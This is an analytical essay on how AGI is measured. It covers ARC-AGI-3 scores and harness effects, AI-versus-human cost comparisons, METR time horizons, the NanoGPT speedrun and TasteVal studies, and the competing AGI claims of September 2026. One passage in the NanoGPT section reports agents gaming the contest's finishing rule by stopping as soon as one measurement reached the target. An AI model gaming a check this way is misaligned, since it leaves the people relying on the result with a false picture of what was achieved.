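When the games came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard set-up, at a cost of $26,098. With a set-up that preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817. With this second set-up and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

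ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. Brute-force programs had behaved that way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a contest on early versions of the games, in which the winning program made 255,964 moves and scored 12.58%. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times with no effect before it learned which cells responded. The best models of 2026 instead tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then use about as many moves as a person. When efficiency is measured in moves, AI reached the behavioural and efficiency thresholds for these games at almost the same time.

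Moves are a useful measure because a move means the same thing for a person and a machine, but counting them leaves out the reasoning in between. A model can consider a thousand possible moves and then make one. The testers could also stop to think, but they had about 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for finishing it, not for saving moves. Trying something was often quicker for them than thinking it through, so part of Astra's lead may come from the testers having less reason to save moves.

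The score also leaves out experience from before the game, which Chollet's definition includes. ARC Prize tries to control for this experience by making each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. This kind of precaution seems to have partly failed with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours although the prompt had not given the code, which suggests its training data included many such puzzles.

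### Why the set-up changed the score

Software called a harness passes each grid to the model and each move back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises old material when the record gets too long. The table shows the cost of each of Astra's runs divided by the 55 semi-private games.

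| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

On the standard harness, the run with the most reasoning was both the best and the cheapest, even though OpenAI charges for reasoning. This is probably because the bill also depends on the number of moves. The harness resends the recent game history with every move. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, this history could reach 175,000 characters, most of them grid cells that count as one token each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so sending a full history would cost up to $1.75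 before any discount for repeated text, even for a wasted move that the model hardly reasoned about.

As an invented example, suppose a person needs 20 moves to finish a level. A model that reasons at length costs $3 a move and finishes in 15 moves, for $45. A model that reasons very little costs $1 a move but gets stuck, and ARC Prize stops it after 100 moves, when it has cost $100. The actual low-effort run does not fit this pattern, since it cost less than the medium-effort run. It also had the lowest score, and a model that gets stuck early incurs no cost on later levels.

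The standard harness makes the problem worse by deleting the model's private reasoning after each move. OpenAI found that this forced its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to work out the game again every time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens. For Astra, the adapter mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

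ARC Prize reports both results. It believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also treats every company's models alike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them and the cost, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember the reasons for their last move and a test of human learning wouldn't erase them after every turn.

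Custom harnesses raise scores too, but the gains may not carry over to other games. In ARC Prize's trials, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens in the game. With this harness, two Claude models together reached about 99% on the public games in July 2026.

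The date on which AI mastered ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on the harness. AI mastered it in July with a custom harness, although only on the easier public games. With the adapter, AI mastered it in September, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). No model had mastered it with the standard harness by early December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%.

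### The price of a game

ARC Prize also measures efficiency in money. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost and calls the relationship between them "a key measure of efficiency". Astra is well behind people by this measure. Its best run cost $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games. That is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much per game.

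The cost ratio depends on what the human cost includes. ARC Prize's payment works out at $77 an hour, mostly for agreeing to come in and take a test. It also covers failed attempts, while Astra finished almost every game. At the 42% success rate on the public games, ARC Prize paid about $35 for each game a person completed, including the $5 bonus. The semi-private games are harder, so each completed one probably cost more.

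The table compares Astra's $342 with several versions of the human cost. The last column uses the formula for the wait between the any-cost and human-cost thresholds, assuming the price of a given score falls by a factor of five each year.

| Human cost | Per game | Astra's cost ratio | Wait until equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per completed game | $35 | 10 | 1.4 years |
| Ten minutes at $100 an hour | $16.67 | 21 | 1.9 years |
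| Pay per attempted game | $12.78 | 27 | 2 years |
| Ten minutes at $25 an hour | $4.17 | 82 | 2.7 years |
| The brain's energy, priced as electricity | 0.067 cents | 510,000 | 8.2 years |

The first four rows are based on the price of a person's work, and their dates differ by little more than a year. Using energy instead moves the date about six years later.

### The energy comparison

ARC Prize calculated the last row from the brain's 20 watts and a price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session. It considers this energy cost a closer comparison with AI than the testers' pay, because the pay mainly compensates them for their time.

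But the figure for Astra is OpenAI's price, which has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, and may include a profit. If electricity made up 1% of that price, counting only electricity would cut the ratio from about 510,000 to about 5,000. The human figure is also too low, because brains run on food rather than electricity. Someone who spends $10 a day on 2,000 calories pays about 1.4 cents for the energy the brain uses in one game, roughly 20 times ARC Prize's figure.

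Comparing energy use directly is better, but it requires knowing what hardware a system ran on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 contest that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card for nine hours. The card draws up to 600 watts, so the run used at most 5.4 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the computer. If the run covered 55 games, the size of each hidden set, that is about 98 watt-hours a game. A brain uses about 3.3 watt-hours in ten minutes. By this estimate, the machine used about 30 times as much energy as a brain, rather than half a million times as much.

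The same run reverses the cost comparison. Even at a generous $10 an hour for the card, each game would cost $1.64, about an eighth of what ARC Prize paid a person to attempt one. Frieder's system scored lower than Astra did with the adapter, but well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on easier games.

Astra and Frieder's system had different amounts of preparation for this kind of game. Frieder compressed an openly available language model to fit on the card, trained it further on records of agents at work, and designed the agent around the contest. The system did not train on the test games, but a person who had prepared this thoroughly would no longer count as a first-time player. Under Chollet's definition, preparation also counts against a system, so a low running cost alone does not show that it learns efficiently.

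### How quickly an ARC score gets cheaper

The first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% at a cost of $4,560 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3 cost about 900 times as much. Another run, which used 1/172 as much computing, scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle, about 5 times what people were paid.

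These prices are estimates. ARC Prize has recalculated the cost of the o3 preview more than once, most recently using the price of o3-pro. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different version.

Two years later, a similar score costs far less, even on a harder test. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 on the earlier test. Frieder's contest entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four small L4 graphics cards for 12 hours. If each card rents for about $1 an hour, the run cost $48, or 40 cents for each of the 120 puzzles on the leaderboard. That is less than 1/10,000 of o3's cost per puzzle, which implies a fall of roughly 100-fold a year, far more than the 5- to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmarks in general.

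The comparison exaggerates the fall in cost, because it uses the hardware cost of a specialised system but an estimated retail price for a general one. But OpenAI had also prepared o3 to some extent, by training it on 75% of the public training puzzles.

Few people expected the efficiency to come so soon. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best contest entry had scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle. They thought engineering could now close most of the accuracy gap, but that the efficiency gap still required "fundamental science and new ideas". Faisal reports that four contest teams had passed 85% by December. Frieder attributes top-ranked performance to many complementary design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough, which suggests that engineering closed much of the efficiency gap too.

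### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

Other people claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize did not. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and each move always has the same effect in the same situation, unlike much of what people learn to do. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire. A few dozen games test only a small part of that range, so they can show that a system falls short of the definition but not that it meets it.

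In a related objection, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Chollet's approach as a whole risks measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, not general intelligence, because it ties the definition so closely to those puzzles. Custom harnesses could raise scores on some games but not others, which gives this objection some support.

ARC Prize's answer is to keep making new tests. In a 2024 article on o3, it suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion fits the definition better than any single score, but it makes the date depend on how inventive the test-makers are, and they can never be sure they have run out of ideas.

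The next test may not fit the criterion. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. If ordinary people also find that hard, a low score for AI will not show that it lacks something most humans have.

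## What AI agents cost per task compared with people

Astra finished ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people, but each game cost about 27 times as much as a human attempt. METR has timed skilled people on the same software tasks it gives to AI agents, and most of the evidence suggests that an agent able to do a task already does it for much less than a person would charge.

### How METR measures a time horizon

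METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals attempt well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
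2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

METR gives each agent enough tokens for its success rate to level off, without comparing the cost to a person's pay. Its headline time horizon therefore measures only what agents can do. METR lists the lack of a cost-based budget as a limitation. It thinks this matters little if an agent stops improving with more tokens while it is still far cheaper than a person, but matters more if the agent is still improving when it costs about as much as one.

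| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The first figure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The last two come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Few of the tasks are that long, and the figures for how long people take on the long ones are mostly guesses, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of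 its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

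Errors in the human times also affect cost comparisons, because those times determine what the human would have charged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

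How long a task takes a person also doesn't reliably indicate how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If an agent spends about the same on both, its cost relative to a person's falls 15-fold from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, without any improvement in the agent.

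### Ord's argument that agents are getting more expensive

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the growth in time horizons depended on growth in spending. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, the cost of having an agent do an hour's worth of human work stays the same. If the cost per task grows sixfold, that hourly cost doubles every year, and the agents' newest abilities become less competitive with human labour.

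Ord asked METR for its cost data, but METR explained that its total spending was not a good measure of what an agent needs to complete a task. METR keeps spending after an agent's performance levels off to be sure that it has stopped improving, and sometimes spends many times more than the agent needed. Ord instead used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows as the budget per task rises.

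Let T(x) be the horizon, in hours, that a model reaches with a budget of x dollars per task. Its hourly cost is x / T(x). Ord picked out two points on each curve:

- **Sweet spot:** the budget at which the hourly cost is lowest. At this point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%.
- **Saturation point:** the budget at which spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord chose this threshold as a rough marker of where the plateau begins, and acknowledged that it was somewhat arbitrary.

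A human software engineer cost $120 an hour on the same chart. The last column divides each model's hourly cost by that figure.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for 2-hour tasks | 0.11 to 1 |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks | 0.33 to 2.9 |

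Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would lag increasingly far behind METR's trend. If so, the any-cost date would keep moving earlier and the human-cost date would fall behind it.

Ord warned against relying heavily on the highest figures. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the price of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

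### The reply: about 3% of human cost

A critic on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion in 2026, using METR's data on individual runs. The critic estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens used and the model's listed prices, then divided it by what a person would have cost for the same task. For successful runs on tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, current frontier models cost about 3% as much as people, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew.

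The critic also calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%.

This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the agents' costs were uncapped or capped at levels from 1/4 down to 1/32 of human cost. A strict cap shortened the horizon somewhat but barely slowed its growth.

The critic traced the disagreement to how Ord calculated hourly cost. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so an occasional success on a very long task raises the 50% horizon. That success requires a budget large enough for the long task. Ord's method then divides this budget by the much shorter horizon.

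Suppose an agent spends $2 on each 1.5-hour task it completes and $20 on each 4-hour one. Its horizon is 1.5 hours only if its occasional successes on 4-hour tasks count, so each task needs a budget of $20. Dividing that budget by the 1.5-hour horizon gives about $13 an hour, but the short tasks cost $1.33 an hour and the long ones $5. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10.

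This objection seems right, because a budget is the most that an agent may spend on a task, and most tasks cost much less. The objection and the uncertainty about OpenAI's prices together remove most of the evidence that agents near their limits cost as much as people.

### What failed attempts add

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, but a company also pays for failures. Cost-of-pass, a measure by Erol and colleagues that METR describes, divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. At the 50% horizon, each success takes two attempts on average. If failures cost as much as successes, the agent's cost rises from 3% to 6% of the human cost. If each failure costs ten times as much as a success, it rises to 33%.

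The critic checked this by including failed runs. The ratio rose for some of OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed little for most of the others. The critic also acknowledged that agents may succeed mainly on the cheapest tasks of a given length, so the 3% may not hold for a typical task. This is less of a problem for the claim that the ratio has not been rising.

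The cost-of-pass also assumes that a failed task is worth trying again. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that retrying often would not help. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose instead that a company gives every task to an agent once and has a person do whatever the agent fails. With a 50% success rate, the average cost is

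3% + 50% × 100% = 53% of the human cost.

The company saves 47% instead of 97%, before counting the cost of finding the failures. METR's tasks come with automatic scoring, but most office work does not. If a person needs ten minutes to check an hour's work, the total cost rises from 53% to about 70% of the cost of having a person do the work.

Agents are cheaper than people on these tasks even after allowing for failures, but the saving depends much more on reliability than on token prices. For METR's software tasks, the behavioural and efficiency thresholds are close together, because agents seem to reach METR's plateau, a behavioural measure, while they are still far cheaper than people.

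Ord may still be right that practical use will lag behind the trend, but because of failures in the models' behaviour, which a lower price would not fix. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Newsroom America reports that models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

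Price still limits which model people use. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 is not worth its price for many tasks. But a buyer who rejects it may choose a cheaper model rather than a person.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

A time horizon treats each task as a pass or a fail. Much research has no fixed pass mark, because a better result is always possible at a higher cost. METR's expenditure horizon suits this kind of work. It is the budget at which the human and agent curves cross, above which people produce better results for the same money.

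METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun found horizons of $0 to about $3,000. The agents started from a program that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. People had already put an estimated 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000, into the contest. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with continuous access to 32 H100 chips. METR then reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance.

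After these checks, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. METR's estimate that each 1% of human progress costs $2,500 is uncertain, so METR repeated the calculation with other values. An agent's percentage speedup at the crossing point equals the horizon divided by the human cost of 1% progress, so we can calculate points on each agent's curve.

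| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost moves the Opus horizon by a factor of 120. The agents lose at large budgets because both curves in the speedup columns are almost flat after the first few thousand dollars, while METR assumes that people keep making progress at the same price.

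The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because their budgets include the cost of experiments, while the human figure covers only labour. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. Correcting this would not change the result much. Even if Opus's experiments had been free, its horizon could be no higher than $3,750, because a 1.5% speedup would be worth only that much human work.

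METR explains the flat curves by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will beat a person at first, but running it twice will not produce twice as many apples. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described most of them as fiddling with settings. Some exploited the finishing rule, for example by stopping as soon as one measurement reached the target.

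The horizon is the spending level at which an agent and a person deliver the same speedup for the same money, so using the agent up to that point saves nothing. METR suggests using the agent only until another dollar would buy more progress from a person, then switching. The saving at that point is smaller than the horizon, and METR thinks it better reflects the agent's economic value, though it is harder to estimate.

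Newer models do better. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun" task and information from Anthropic. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs on a related contest about optimizers, the part of a training program that adjusts the model. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. These results do not include dollar costs, so they do not give new expenditure horizons, but they suggest the July figures are already out of date.

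### Efficiency in experiments

AI companies have limited computing for experiments, so a researcher who needs fewer experiments is valuable even at a high salary. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this efficiency on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A person or a model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

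Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

It was also much cheaper. An average run cost $282, about 3% of the $9,123 for an expert at $119 an hour. The older Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, slightly below the experts, and already cost about $190 a run. On these tasks, models cost far less than experts before they matched the experts' use of computing, so they reached the any-cost and human-cost thresholds at the same time.

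When experiments cost far more than a researcher's time, reducing the computing they need can save more than replacing the researcher. In a hypothetical project, the experiments need $1 million of computing and $9,000 of a researcher's time. A free model that chooses experiments as well as the researcher saves $9,000. A model that costs as much as the researcher but cuts the computing needed by a factor of 2.3 saves about $565,000.

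Progress also appears faster when measured by efficiency than by behaviour. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months. Their final score relative to the expert, however much of the 40 hours they used, has doubled every 14.6 months. At these rates, an eightfold improvement would take nine months for the compute multiplier and more than three and a half years for the final score.

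TasteVal's results seem to conflict with those of the NanoGPT study, in which agents lost to people at budgets above about $3,000. Opus 5.5 is newer than the agents in that study, but the tasks also differ. Contributors to NanoGPT and their predecessors had already spent thousands of hours on it and found many of the easy improvements, while Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch. They classified 540 official submissions from models, and none contained an invented component. Combining known methods was enough to beat the experts on new problems, but it may not be enough on a heavily optimised problem like NanoGPT.

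The tasks are also easier to check than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the lower figure probably understates the model's ability, because the experts could see the scoring method. TasteVal also provides the problems, so it doesn't test the skill of choosing one worth solving.

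### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

When an agent costs more than a person, how long it takes to reach human cost depends on how quickly the price of the same performance falls. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

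The cost of achieving a particular result can fall much faster. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of the report's examples, in which the cost per question of scoring 75% on a test of advanced science questions fell from about $0.30 in January 2025 to $0.0004 in mid-2026, or roughly 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the 13-fold average is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing.

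In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline across the listed prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points, or about 2.1-fold, a year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

| Measurement | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| Roodman: cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
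| Gundlach and colleagues: price of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI: token prices at equal performance, 2023–2025 | 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the task |
| Erol and colleagues: cost-of-pass on two mathematics benchmarks | 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold |
| Zhu: listed prices adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu: price per completed task | No fall |

Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who wants the same result every year and always switches to the cheapest model that achieves it. Zhu's per-task figure is closer to what someone sees if their models use more reasoning each year. Roodman's and Gundlach's figures fit the wait between the two thresholds better, because that wait is for a fixed level of performance.

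They may still be too high for real work. Many cheap models are distilled, meaning their developers trained them to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A small model that matches a large one on science questions may not match it on a long software project.

The table below applies the waiting-time formula to two cost ratios for versions of o3. The lower ratio is Ord's figure of 2.9 for software tasks, which is probably too high. The higher ratio is roughly 900, for the preview version's best run on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. At the critic's ratio of 0.03, the agent is already cheaper than a person, so there is no wait.

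| Yearly fall in price | Wait if k = 2.9 | Wait if k = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold | 5 months | 2.7 years |

Even if Ord's most expensive case is accurate, it delays the human-cost date by less than a year and a half. The delay is long only when a developer spends hundreds of times the human cost to reach a score early, as OpenAI did with o3. In that case, even the fastest row underestimated how quickly the cost would fall, because within two years Frieder's specialised contest entry reached a similar score on a harder test at well below human cost.

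## The AGI claims of September 2026, judged by each definition

Within days of GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. Whether they were right depends on which of the definitions covered so far one uses.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected that everyone would recognise the moment AGI arrived, but it "hasn't played out like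 that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Like the LEAP panel's majority vote, this is a prediction about opinion, and it could come true without anyone measuring what the models can do.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) and promised 400,000 more (The Next Web 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). He had said much the same in March, but about a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune 2026). On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang described AGI as a senseless milestone that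 AI had already reached for certain tasks, according to TechSpot.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man's September statement gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made the same complaint within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

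Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that this definition contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions determine which work counts as valuable. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

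*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes checking who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict and who may revise it. Someone with a financial interest in a claim is a poor judge of it, even if the claim is true. Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model. Marcus has an interest on the other side because he has made a bet about what AI will be able to do.

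### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which is linked to an annual conference and a journal on AGI, wrote that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so it assessed Astra against many of the tests proposed since Turing's. It listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain. Other tests require a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

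Astra's scores were uneven on the tests that OpenAI did run. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These percentages do not compare Astra with people, so 41.4% on AutomationBench could be better or worse than a competent employee's score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

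Astra scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on one broad average, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In the results OpenAI published with the release, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who thought Astra was AGI because of its average performance should have thought the same of Fable 5.1.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. In the same month OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Which system did the work matters only under some definitions. HLMI requires only that "unaided machines" can do every task, so a thousand specialised systems could together meet it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, discussed below,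 requires a single AI to have all the abilities.

### Why researchers disagree about the same model

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word takes a lot of knowledge about the world, so he suggests that a machine that masters language gains much broader abilities.

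Language and reasoning are separable in the human brain, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess and do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about breadth, but his definition sets almost no standard of performance, so a model could meet it decades before anyone would hire it.

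A group of philosophers and scientists also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. That is a stronger claim, since "human-level" implies a standard of performance as well as breadth.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how much today's systems consume. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. He said it would be more compact than a person and would reason better despite having read far less. His standard is stricter than the efficiency definition, which requires only that a machine use no more resources than a human does.

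His argument about learning is good, since training a frontier model takes far more computation than a brain performs by age 30. But his point about simple questions is weaker, because a trained model that reads at human speed may need less computation than a brain.

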